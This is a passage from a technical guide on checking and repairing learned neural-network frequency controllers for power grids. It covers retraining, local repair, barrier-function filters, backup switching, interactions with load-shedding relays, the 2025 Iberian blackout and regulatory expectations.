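where the margin is the distance in hertz between the starting frequency and the limit. If d is larger than u_max and the loss is permanent, every controller fails eventually. The remedies are then more power, a smaller loss, or disconnecting customers. The 0.6 seconds could still matter if help is on its way. If governors supplied the missing 0.05 p.u. after 2.4 seconds, the perfect controller would hold frequency just above 58 Hz, while the original network would already have let it through.

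Now suppose the inverter can deliver 0.25 p.u. Full power would match the loss and hold frequency at 58.8 Hz, but the network's output never exceeds 0.2 p.u. The network now causes the violation, so changing the controller can fix it. The battery examples below use this larger inverter.

### Restricting the conditions of use

The easiest option is to keep the network and make a weaker claim about it. If the loss never exceeds 0.2 p.u., the battery network keeps frequency at or above 58.5 Hz from any starting frequency between 58.5 and 60 Hz. Its command reaches 0.2 p.u. at 58.5 Hz, and in this model it reacts quickly enough not to overshoot.

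*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from spacecraft docking. One learned controller failed in about 4% of simulated runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the target. The verifier still proved that the unchanged controller was safe from a specified region of starting states.

If the controller is safe only under certain conditions, somebody has to make sure those conditions hold. A grid operator can't choose how much generation fails, but can see which large units are running and how much inertia they provide, and can switch the learned controller off when a single failure could exceed 0.2 p.u. Two units failing together could still exceed that limit.

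Unlike widening the band, as Maiti and Dey did, restricting the conditions leaves the equipment limit where it was.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers can add the counterexamples to the training data, train the network further and check it again. This works with any type of network and may also improve its ordinary performance. But training adjusts weights that affect the network's commands in every grid state, so removing one violation can create another, and the cycle of training and checking is not guaranteed to end.

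Kresse and colleagues tried this on learned cruise controllers that must not hit a car ahead. In one set of tests, they supplied the exact "losing set", the states from which no command can prevent a collision, such as when the car is too close and too fast to brake in time. Retraining then produced controllers that the verifiers certified. For controllers built from lookup tables, retraining took about 25 seconds and changed about 97% of the commands. For ReLU networks, it took about half an hour on average and changed 48%.

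In another test, the ReLU controllers were trained for 200,000 more steps with only the definition of a collision supplied. Some became much worse at the task, and all of them still collided in at least one simulated run. A grid engineer who plans to retrain should therefore first work out as much of the losing set as possible. The available-power calculation gives part of it. With a permanent loss of 0.25 p.u. and a 0.2 p.u. inverter, for example, every state is a losing state.

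### Repairing only the part that failed

A repair changes commands only where they lead to a violation. The difficulty is that the bad command may come several steps before the violation. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, uses the failed reachability calculation to find it:

1. Compute the reachable states forwards until the controller's next command could lead into the unsafe set or a known losing state.
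2. Look for a different command that avoids this.
3. If there isn't one, go back a control step and look for a command that leaves a safe choice at the following step too. Keep going back if necessary.
4. Choose one command for each affected part of the state space so that all the repairs work together, and stay close to the original commands.
5. Recompute the reachable states from the earliest step that the repair affects, and continue.

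The method needs a controller that gives one fixed command throughout each small cell of the state space. Kresse and colleagues used lookup tables, trained much like neural networks. The repair is a list of cells with corrected commands, and the controller is unchanged in every other cell. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe in the model. Under stated assumptions, the method always finishes, though its result may be "unknown".

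| Benchmark | Controllers certified | Extent of the repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | 8% to 13% of commands on average | 2 to 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15, 23 and 65 min |
| Car avoiding obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 cells | 42 s |

All nine controllers ended with a certificate, including the docking controller, which needed no repair. For cruise control, the lower figures are for runs in which the method had the exact losing set. The repairs also raised the cruise controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

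The car controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs before its repair, but the verifier could not certify it. The simulated runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells. The repair may have removed rare failures, or it may have changed safe commands because the reachable set was too large. An engineer might accept this uncertainty because the repair changed only 39 cells.

None of the benchmarks is a power grid, and all have far fewer state variables than a grid with ten generators. An engineer would also have to train the frequency controller as lookup tables from the start, since the method can't repair an ordinary ReLU network. *REASSURE*, an older repair method that Kresse and colleagues included in their comparison, does work on ReLU networks. It changed only 1.2% of the commands in the cruise-control test, but the patch gave the network a structure their verifier could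 not handle, so they could not certify it.

The battery network is small enough to repair by hand. Replacing 1.5 with 2 in its second ReLU gives

p₂ = −x − 2

The command now keeps rising past its old limit of 0.2 p.u. as frequency falls below 58.5 Hz. After a permanent loss of 0.25 p.u., frequency settles at 58.25 Hz, where the battery's output equals the loss. The network's commands above 58.5 Hz are unchanged.

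### Control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between the network and the equipment and changes a command only when it would break a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the permitted band, zero at its edges and negative outside. For frequency, a common choice is

h = Δmax² − (f − 60)²

With Δmax = 2 Hz, h is 4 at 60 Hz, 0 at 58 and 62 Hz, and −0.41 at 57.9 Hz. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

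dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

For the battery, the frequency equation is df/dt = 6(u − d). Below 60 Hz, putting it into the condition gives

u ≥ d − γ(4 − x²) / (12|x|)

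Let the loss d be 0.25 p.u. and γ be 1 per second. At 58.8 Hz the battery must supply at least 0.07 p.u., so the filter leaves the network's command of 0.14 p.u. unchanged. At 58.2 Hz the minimum is 0.21 p.u., which is more than the network's largest command. As frequency falls, the filter starts to add power at about 58.28 Hz and raises the command to 0.25 p.u. at the 58 Hz limit. With the smaller 0.2 p.u. inverter, no command meets the condition below 58.28 Hz, and the filter can't prevent the violation.

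The formula contains d, the size of the loss, which no meter measures directly. A filter can estimate d from how fast frequency falls, but its guarantee then depends on the estimate. It can instead always assume the largest possible loss, which is safe but makes the battery supply more power than necessary after smaller losses. A larger γ makes the filter act later, which interferes less with the network but leaves less room for errors and delays.

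### A barrier filter on two test grids

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, designed a filter for grid models that include the power-flow equations, so it can protect voltages as well as frequencies. Their limits are 59.5 to 60.5 Hz for each generator's frequency and 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. for voltage.

In their models, a command affects frequency only after it has passed through a smoothing stage that they add, then the governor, and then the generator's inertia. The first rate of change of h doesn't depend on the command at all, so they differentiate h three times. With constant gains, the conditions are:

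ψ₁ = dh/dt + γ₁h

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + γ₂ψ₁

ψ₃ = dψ₂/dt + γ₃ψ₂ ≥ 0

The command appears in ψ₃. If h, ψ₁ and ψ₂ start at or above zero and the filter keeps ψ₃ at or above zero, h stays at or above zero. Voltage needs four or five differentiations, depending on the equipment.

Every 0.02 seconds, the filter searches for the command closest to the original that satisfies the conditions for all the generators and voltages. Whether any permitted command can satisfy a given condition can be tested exactly by inserting the most helpful command and checking whether the condition still fails. This test covers one condition at a time, so it can miss conflicts between conditions that are each achievable alone. When the filter can't satisfy every condition, it allows a violation but penalises its size, and Albustami and colleagues derive a bound on how far h can then fall below zero.

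The first test of the filter used the Kundur two-area system, a standard model with four generators. When one generator tripped, frequency left the 0.5 Hz band with or without the filter. The worst deviation, converted to hertz, was about 0.66 Hz without the filter and 0.62 Hz with it. The governors did not have enough permitted power to reduce the deviation further. Frequency stayed well inside 58 to 62 Hz in both cases, but the simulation ended one second after the trip. In a separate test, the filter prevented a voltage violation when demand rose by 5%.

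On the ten-generator New England grid, the ordinary governors kept frequency in the band after a trip, and the filter sent no commands. Yet the reported margins correspond to worst deviations of about 0.25 Hz without the filter and 0.09 Hz with it, a difference that an idle filter can't have caused. When demand rose by 20%, the simulation without the filter ended in voltage collapse after 2.61 seconds, but the grid survived with the filter on, although some voltages still left their band.

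The formal proofs cover much milder events. Before deployment, a reachability calculation tracks the grid and filter together. Whenever the filter might act, the calculation lets the filter's command take any value within its limits. This is valid but ignores the link between command and frequency, as in the loose battery calculation.

For the New England grid, demand rose by 2% over 0.8 seconds, with an uncertainty of 1%. The calculation took about eight minutes and proved that all ten generators stayed within 0.1 Hz of 60 Hz for 2.5 seconds. But the filter responds to a generator only once its frequency is about 0.11 Hz off. It would have stayed idle throughout, so the result is stronger evidence about the ordinary governors than about the filter. The other proof concerns voltages on the Kundur system, also for a 2% rise in demand. Albustami and colleagues say they can't certify the harder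 cases because the filter lacks the power to meet its conditions in those cases.

The theory also assumes that the equations and disturbances are smooth. Real controllers have hard limits on their outputs, and many have deadbands, ranges in which they ignore small errors. The theory handles neither, and the test scenarios were designed to avoid them. A generator trip was modeled as two smooth periods with a sudden change of model between them. The filter also needs measurements or estimates of the grid's whole state, the disturbance, and the disturbance's rates of change.

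The filter is fast enough for frequency, never needing more than 1.6 milliseconds per step, but voltage calculations occasionally took longer than the 20 milliseconds available. Setting up the equations took minutes for the New England grid and did not finish in a practical time for a 140-node grid. None of the tests used a learned controller, although the method allows one.

### Controllers that are safe by construction

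Some designers build the restriction into the network before training. Tabas and Zhang begin with a simple linear controller and compute an invariant set that the grid can't leave under any permitted disturbance. At each step they work out which commands keep the next state in the set for every permitted disturbance, and the network chooses only among these.

If the loss can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 p.u. and the invariant set is 58 to 60 Hz, the safe commands for the battery at 58.3 Hz run from 0.15 to 0.25 p.u. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts −1 to 0.15 p.u. and 1 to 0.25 p.u. An output of 0 gives the linear controller's command, about 0.21 p.u. if that controller adds 0.125 p.u. per hertz. Every output gives a safe command, even if the network is untrained.

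With several inverters, the safe commands form a many-sided shape, and the formula stretches or shrinks the network's output to fit it. This takes much less computation than Albustami and colleagues' filter, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. The formula is also differentiable, so the network can learn with the restriction in place instead of having its commands corrected afterwards.

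Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a grid with nine nodes, three generators and three controllable inverters. The learned controller cost less to run than the linear one and had the same guarantee. They also trained an ordinary network with a penalty for violations. It eventually stayed within the limit in training but exceeded it again in testing. Their plots of these results show a limit on the generators' rotor angles, not their frequencies. The guarantee applies to a linear model with bounded disturbances, though a designer can treat the model's error as an extra disturbance.

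Other designs guarantee stability, meaning the grid settles after a disturbance. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2022) proved that a controller stabilizes the grid in their model if its response is zero at zero frequency deviation and grows steadily with the deviation. They built neural networks whose response always has this shape. Each controller needs to measure only its local frequency, and the guarantee holds for most grid layouts and parameters.

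Stability doesn't guarantee that frequency stays within a given band. The original battery network is stable, yet after a loss of 0.15 p.u., frequency settles at 58.75 Hz, low enough to trigger load shedding in Texas. Cui and colleagues penalize the largest frequency deviation in training, so their networks learn to reduce it, but they set no hard limit on it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yuan, Zhao and Cortés, 2022) guarantees both stability and safety. Its neural networks choose commands freely while frequency is near its normal value. Past a threshold, a limit on the command becomes stricter, and at the edge of the band the command must stop frequency from moving further out. For stability, some nodes can contribute less if others make up for it.

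The guarantee puts no limit on the controller's power because it puts no limit on the disturbance. This is a large gap for anyone buying a battery. In the battery example, such a controller would call for 0.25 p.u. at 58 Hz to offset a 0.25 p.u. loss. If the inverter could supply only 0.2 p.u., the guarantee would no longer apply. A designer could use the method after calculating the largest disturbance and confirming that the equipment can match it.

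Kamal and colleagues prove stability for a reduced linear model of a microgrid. Their network learned from example solutions that had to meet the frequency limit, but nothing enforces the limit on the network itself. Because it copies those solutions imperfectly, frequency dropped slightly below the limit in some runs of the reduced model. Their better suggestion for handling this is to train with a stricter limit. They also argue that such short dips don't usually trip relays, because relays act after a delay, but the Texas stages have no deliberate delay.

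In their detailed simulation, a sudden shortage of 0.75 MW pulled frequency down to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. They also added a deadband after the network to suppress small unwanted commands, but the stability proof doesn't include it.

| Method | Does it guarantee the band? | Does it guarantee settling? | Does it respect power limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
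| Tabas and Zhang | Yes, for bounded disturbances in a linear model | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues | No | Yes, from a wide range of states | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, near normal operation | No |
| Kamal and colleagues | No, only learned from examples | Yes, in a reduced linear model | Only in the examples |
| Albustami and colleagues | Yes, while a suitable command exists | No | Yes |

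For a check against 58 to 62 Hz, the second column matters most. Tabas and Zhang's design fits best when the grid is close to linear and engineers can bound the disturbances. If no invariant set exists for those disturbances, the method fails during design, before anyone connects the controller.

### Switching to a backup controller

In a simplex architecture, a learned controller runs most of the time, and a simpler, proven backup controller takes over when the grid frequency is close to leaving the 58 to 62 Hz range. The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the frequency in that range. The proof covers the backup and the switching rule, so nobody has to verify the learned controller.

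For the battery, the backup can order the full 0.25 p.u., which is enough to stop frequency from falling when losses are at most 0.25 p.u. In the worst case, the network orders no power, and frequency drops by up to 0.75 Hz before the next reading. If the backup takes over at every reading below 58.75 Hz, frequency can't fall below 58 Hz, whatever the network does. A separate rule would have to cover the 62 Hz limit.

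This rule switches earlier than necessary. A better rule would use the network's actual command to calculate where frequency could be at the next reading. In the 0.25 p.u. counterexample, it would leave the original network in control until frequency reached 58.02 Hz, then switch and hold frequency there. Switching that late leaves almost no room for meter errors, so a real design would add a margin.

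Damare, Roy and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a design called Bb-Simplex, which uses a barrier function to prove that the backup controller is safe and automatically derives the switching rule from the same function. They tested it with a neural controller for a microgrid on a real-time simulator. The switching rule was not overly cautious, and the microgrid stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller. The safety limit in those tests was on voltage, so the results support the method but don't establish that it would keep frequency within a band.

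Switching to a backup controller suits networks that are too large to verify or that keep training while they run. It is cruder than a barrier filter because the backup completely replaces the network's command. The designer needs a rule for returning control to the network, or the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the threshold.

### What has to be proved again

Every change to the controller affects some earlier results and leaves others intact.

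| Change | Results that remain valid | What engineers have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower conditions of use | Any proof for wider conditions | Safety within the new range, and that operators can enforce it |
| Retraining | Evidence that the grid model matches the real grid | Every property of the network and the closed loop |
| Local repair | Reachable sets up to the first step that uses a changed command | All later steps, and any other property that the changed commands affect |
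| Barrier filter | Limits on the network's own commands before filtering | That a suitable command always exists and that the filter computes it in time |
| Backup controller | Limits on the network's own commands before switching | Safety of the backup and of the moment of switching |
| New equipment or lower inertia | Properties of the network alone | The grid model and every result that depends on it |

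Repairing the battery network locally avoids repeating part of the verification. The earlier proof showed that frequency stays at or above 58.75 Hz for losses between 0.10 and 0.15 p.u. The repair changes commands only below 58.5 Hz, so that proof still holds. Larger losses, up to 0.25 p.u., need a new proof. After retraining, engineers would have to redo both proofs, because even a small adjustment to the first ReLU would change the commands above 58.75 Hz.

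## What a verdict means for equipment protection

A "safe" verdict on a learned controller should not change how protection engineers set the relays that disconnect customers, lines and generators when something goes wrong. The verdict covers only one grid model, one input set, a stated range of disturbances and a fixed period. Relays must respond to whatever happens, including a failed inverter, a faulty meter or a bigger loss of generation than anyone allowed for.

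The verdict gives the engineer a reason to let the controller run alongside the relays, but the two should be able to fail independently. If both measure frequency from the same voltage transformer, one fault can give both a wrong reading. If the controller can change relay settings, an attacker who takes over the controller can change them too.

After an "unknown" verdict, the engineer knows no more about the worst case than before the check and should plan as if it had not been run. An "unsafe" verdict is harder to interpret, mostly because of the relays.

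### Why the relays belong in the model

The running example passes a check against 58 Hz, but its frequency falls to 58.75 Hz, below the thresholds for the first two load-shedding stages in Maiti and Dey's relay table (59.3 and 58.9 Hz). Those stages would disconnect 15% of demand, which would also change the subsequent frequency.

Suppose the loss is a constant 0.10 p.u., frequency starts at 58.8 Hz, and both stages act at once. If demand equals the system's rated power, the stages remove 0.15 p.u. of demand, turning the 0.10 p.u. shortage into a 0.05 p.u. surplus.

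| Time | Model without relays | Model with load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 58.80 Hz | 58.80 Hz |
| 1 s | 58.97 Hz | 59.60 Hz |
| 2 s | 58.99 Hz | 59.90 Hz |
| 4 s | 59.00 Hz | 60.50 Hz |
| 8 s | 59.00 Hz | 61.70 Hz |

The battery supplies nothing above 59.5 Hz, and nothing else in this model absorbs the surplus. Frequency reaches 61.8 Hz after about 8.3 seconds, and at that frequency all generation trips immediately according to Maiti and Dey's table. A ten-second check of this case returns "safe" if the model omits the relays and "unsafe" if it includes them. Governors on a real grid would cut generation as frequency rose, so the rebound would be smaller, but more detailed simulations show that it can still be large enough to trip generators.

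A passing verdict also doesn't account for how long generators can run at low frequency. The repaired battery network from the previous section can settle at 58.25 Hz and still pass, but in Maiti and Dey's table all generators trip after 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz. Load shedding would normally act first and raise the frequency, but the grid would then no longer follow the path in the proof.

The model also needs the load-shedding settings actually in use. Jones, Sibhat and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Underfrequency Load-Shedding Solution to Avoid Blackouts*, list the third Texas stage at 58.5 Hz and allow each stage up to half a second of deliberate delay. Maiti and Dey put it at 58.3 Hz with no delay. A check that uses the wrong settings can miscalculate both the number of customers disconnected and the size of the rebound.

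### Coordination on transmission networks

A relay or a controller can overcorrect because its actions take time to have an effect. In Jones and colleagues' calculation, a relay waits 0.1 seconds after frequency crosses its threshold, and the circuit breaker takes almost 0.07 seconds more. In much of the central United States, the thresholds for disconnecting successive blocks of customers are 0.3 Hz apart. If frequency falls faster than 1.8 Hz per second, it reaches the second threshold before the first block is off, and the relays disconnect both blocks even if one would have been enough.

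Jones and colleagues tested this on a 2,000 MW model based on the utility Xcel Energy's grid in Texas and New Mexico. In one version, wind turbines connected through inverters replaced about two thirds of the conventional generation. Losing 435 MW of generation then made frequency fall at about 3.5 Hz per second. All three stages acted, shedding 600 MW of load, and frequency rebounded from 58.44 to 64.23 Hz. Jones and colleagues report that five of the 13 losses tested on this version reached a frequency at which generators may trip immediately, but their results table lists six, including one at 61.81 Hz, just over the limit.

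Inverter response can matter as much as relay settings. Chen, Haddadi and colleagues, in *Impact of IBR Control on the Performance of Under-Frequency Load Shedding Scheme*, simulated the loss of a large generator on a grid with three 250 MW load-shedding stages, using the same relay settings in three cases. With conventional generators only, the relays shed 500 MW. When inverters that gave no fast frequency support replaced 27% of the generation, the relays shed 750 MW and frequency rebounded past 61.8 Hz. When the same inverters used fast, grid-forming control, the relays shed 250 MW. A learned controller in an inverter can therefore change how many customers lose power without sending a command to a relay.

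Fast support works only while the inverter has spare power. With one choice of control settings, the inverter in Chen and colleagues' simulation reached its current limit 1.66 seconds after the loss, and the grid became unstable. A model that leaves out this limit would not show this failure.

An agent that sheds load itself, as Maiti and Dey's does, can respond to the same shortfall as the relays and shed too much. Suppose the running example's grid loses 0.15 p.u., there is no battery, and the agent orders 15% of demand disconnected when frequency falls to 59.35 Hz. If the order takes a second to reach the breakers, relays at 59.3 and 58.9 Hz will already have shed 15%. The order then removes another 15%, and the surplus raises frequency by 0.9 Hz per second, to 61.8 Hz about three seconds later. The relays can also shed too little, because a relay stage has nothing left to shed if the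 agent has already disconnected its customers. The model therefore has to track which customers are still connected, and the simplest remedy is probably to give the agent and the relays separate groups of customers.

A controller can also keep frequency just high enough to prevent load shedding that would have helped it recover. If it holds frequency at 59.35 Hz, the 59.3 Hz stage never acts, but in Maiti and Dey's table all generation trips after nine minutes at 59.4 Hz. Texas and the western grid have extra load-shedding stages for when frequency stalls like this. According to Jones and colleagues, those in Texas act after 90, 120 and 150 seconds at 59.5 Hz, and those in the west act after 15 to 60 seconds at 59.3 or 59.5 Hz. A ten-second check ends before any of these timers runs out. The engineer can lengthen the check or require that frequency be back above 59.5 Hz by a certain time.

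Simple rules already control frequency well, so a learned controller has to be compared with them. On the version of Jones and colleagues' grid with the most wind power, 200 MW of batteries that fed in power when frequency fell below 59.5 Hz cut the load shed across the 13 cases from 6,000 to 3,800 MW, with no rebound above 60.51 Hz. Jones and colleagues' patent-pending relay design, which sheds more load when frequency falls faster, kept rebounds below 60.7 Hz in all 52 cases across four versions of the grid.

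Relays that shed load according to how fast frequency falls make coordination harder to model, because a controller that slows the fall also reduces how much load they shed. Simulated relays may also not match real ones. When Jones and colleagues replayed 11 simulated events into a physical relay, it mismeasured the rate of fall in one because of a brief jump in the voltage signal. Repeating the simulation with that error lowered the minimum frequency by 0.15 Hz but left the final frequency unchanged. A difference of 0.15 Hz is enough to change a verdict when the margin is small.

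### Distribution networks and islanded microgrids

More and more homes and businesses have solar panels or batteries, which disconnect according to their own settings. A disturbance can therefore grow after it starts, and the check's limit on the size of the loss has to include these later disconnections. Suppose the battery grid loses a 0.15 p.u. power station and the disturbance then trips another 0.06 p.u. of rooftop solar. The total loss of 0.21 p.u. is more than the original controller can command. Frequency falls below 58.5 Hz and reaches 58 Hz about eight seconds later, even though the proof for losses up to 0.15 p.u. is still correct.

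Solar panels can also reverse the effect of load shedding. Relays usually disconnect whole feeders, the lines that run from a substation to a group of customers. If the customers on a feeder use 10 MW while their panels produce 14 MW, disconnecting it removes a net 4 MW of supply from the grid. Owonikoko, Elsaadany and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Framework for Selecting Under-frequency Load Shedding Parameters*, warn that this makes the frequency drop worse. Disconnecting the same feeder after sunset would help. A model that gives each relay stage a fixed share of demand can therefore predict that shedding will help when it would do harm.

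The share also varies for ordinary reasons. Jones and colleagues audited hourly data for October 2023 and found that the utility's third stage covered less than its intended 10% of demand in 55 of 744 hours. The engineer can check the controller against a range of shares for each stage, with a negative lower limit if the feeder sometimes exports power.

Voltage also affects frequency, because many devices draw less power when voltage drops. Elsaadany, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding*, compared a one-machine frequency model with a full simulation of a 23-node grid. The two agreed well when both ignored voltage, but the one-machine model was no longer accurate once the simulation included it. The battery example also uses a one-machine model, so its margins should not be used directly in a relay study.

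A local frequency reading can also be misleading about the state of the main grid. When a substation loses its only transmission line, large motors keep turning briefly and hold up the voltage as they slow down. The frequency there falls sharply even though the main grid is fine, and Jones and colleagues explain that a relay with too short a delay can disconnect customers unnecessarily. A learned controller at that substation would receive the same readings, so the set of inputs used to check it should include them.

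An islanded microgrid, one that has separated from the main grid, has its own frequency and usually very little inertia. The battery controller was safe with an inertia constant of 5 seconds. With 1 second, the step equation on the sloping part of the network's response becomes

x⁺ = −2x − 1.5 − 15d

so any distance from the balance point doubles at every reading and changes sign. The controller now drives frequency up and down instead of steadying it. A loss of 0.25 p.u. would also take frequency from 60 to 58 Hz in about 0.27 seconds, possibly before the controller takes its next reading. If the microgrid has no rotating generators at all, its inverters set the frequency and the equation no longer applies. A controller that has to work in both conditions needs a separate check for each, plus one for the moment of separation.

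### After an unsafe verdict

An "unsafe" verdict comes with a counterexample that the checker has already confirmed in its own model. The engineer should replay it in a detailed simulation that includes the relays. Jones and colleagues used a commercial tool that simulates a grid and its relays together, with models of more than 7,400 types of relay. If frequency stays between 58 and 62 Hz in the detailed simulation, the engineer still needs to find out whether a relay prevented the violation or the checker's simpler model was wrong.

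In the earlier counterexample, the grid lost 0.25 p.u. and frequency fell from 58.8 to 58 Hz in about two seconds. When the model includes Maiti and Dey's load-shedding stages, the first two disconnect 0.15 p.u. of demand at the start. The battery covers the remaining 0.10 p.u., and frequency rises to 59 Hz. Without the battery, frequency would fall to 58.3 Hz in about 0.8 seconds, and the third stage would disconnect another 10% of demand. Withholding the controller because it failed the check would therefore make this event worse. However, the controller leaves frequency at 59 Hz, so something else has to raise it within the nine minutes that the generator relays allow.

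The engineer also has to judge how likely the counterexample is, which depends on demand at the time as well as on the equipment. Xcel's grid has a peak demand of 6,200 MW, its largest power station supplies 1,080 MW, and its normal limit on imports is 1,345 MW. At peak, losing all the imports would remove 22% of supply, so a 25% loss would require a larger failure. If demand were only 4,000 MW, losing the same imports would remove 34%.

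Rare events still matter because load shedding exists to handle them. Southern California in 2011 and South Australia in 2016 each suddenly lost imports equal to almost half of local demand. Every load-shedding stage acted in both cases, but both areas still blacked out. An engineer who dismisses a counterexample as too unlikely should record why, and which relay would act if it happened.

Engineers should keep the controller off the grid if it causes the violation, for example by charging a battery during a shortage, or if no relay could act in time. If the violation occurs only under conditions that operators can recognise, such as low inertia, restricting the controller's use may be enough. If the equipment is too weak for the disturbance, the controller may still be worth having, and engineers should compare the outcome with and without it.

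### What a frequency check misses

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a failure that began with a voltage problem. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes it as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The 49-member panel also included regulators.

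Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment in every cycle without delivering net energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many solar and wind plants in Spain absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose. High voltage then tripped some plants, which stopped absorbing reactive power, and voltage rose further.

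At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW tripped near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW across several provinces. Frequency then fell from its normal 50 Hz, and at 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding began to disconnect customers at 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*, but it could not stop the collapse.

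In the Spanish blackout, each loss of generation raised the voltage, which caused the next loss. A frequency check that treats each loss as an outside event would not have found this sequence. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the full loss at more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds. An engineer could have included a loss that large in the check, but would have had little reason to do so without a model of voltage.

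More inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid either, according to the expert panel's simulations, reported by Power Magazine. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), also said that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. It blamed power stations that had not controlled voltage as required, an explanation in which it has an obvious interest. The panel did find that some conventional power stations fell short, but it also pointed to equipment on the grid itself. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, had to be switched by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

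Load shedding can make an overvoltage worse because lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports that Spanish government investigators thought load shedding might have added to the surge. A learned agent that disconnects customers to stop frequency from falling could do the same and still pass a frequency check.

Some generators also had overvoltage thresholds set below the required level, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Small rooftop systems tripped too, and operators could not observe or control most of them. A model in which every device followed the rules would have been too optimistic.

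The engineer can cover voltage by adding another half-space to the unsafe set for each node, such as voltage above 420 kV. That is the top of the normal range for lines of this class in most of Europe. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. The limit in the check should therefore be well below the voltage at which equipment disconnects. The model must then include reactive power, voltage controllers and overvoltage relays.

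Even established checks cover only what their designers put into them. According to Digital Substation, a trade site, the Iberian grid had that morning passed its routine security calculations, which test whether a grid can survive the loss of any single component. An ENTSO-E panel also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

### What grid authorities expect

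The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. An agent that sheds load in an emergency would plausibly qualify, but a controller that only lowers running costs might not. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act does not require reachability analysis or any other kind of proof. Human oversight is hard to apply to a controller that acts within a second, so in practice people would have to set its limits beforehand and be able to switch it off.

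In North America, NERC's standards for load shedding and generator relays apply regardless of what kind of controller runs beside the relays. They contain no separate test for neural networks, but they do restrict what an agent could take over. Jones and colleagues rejected one type of relay because its variable delay did not fit their region's rules, which require a fixed frequency threshold and a trip within half a second. Their design needs the regional planner's approval and may need a change to the regional standard. An agent that chooses its own thresholds would probably face at least the same obstacles, even with a valid proof.

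The Iberian panel's recommendations, as Power Magazine lists them, are voluntary and do not single out AI, but several would apply to a learned controller. The panel wants operators to confirm that protection settings match what the grid needs, investigate every unexpected generator trip, and hold joint emergency drills with power producers. It also wants companies to be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. For a learned controller, that data would have to include the measurements it received, the commands it gave and the exact version of the neural network that was running.
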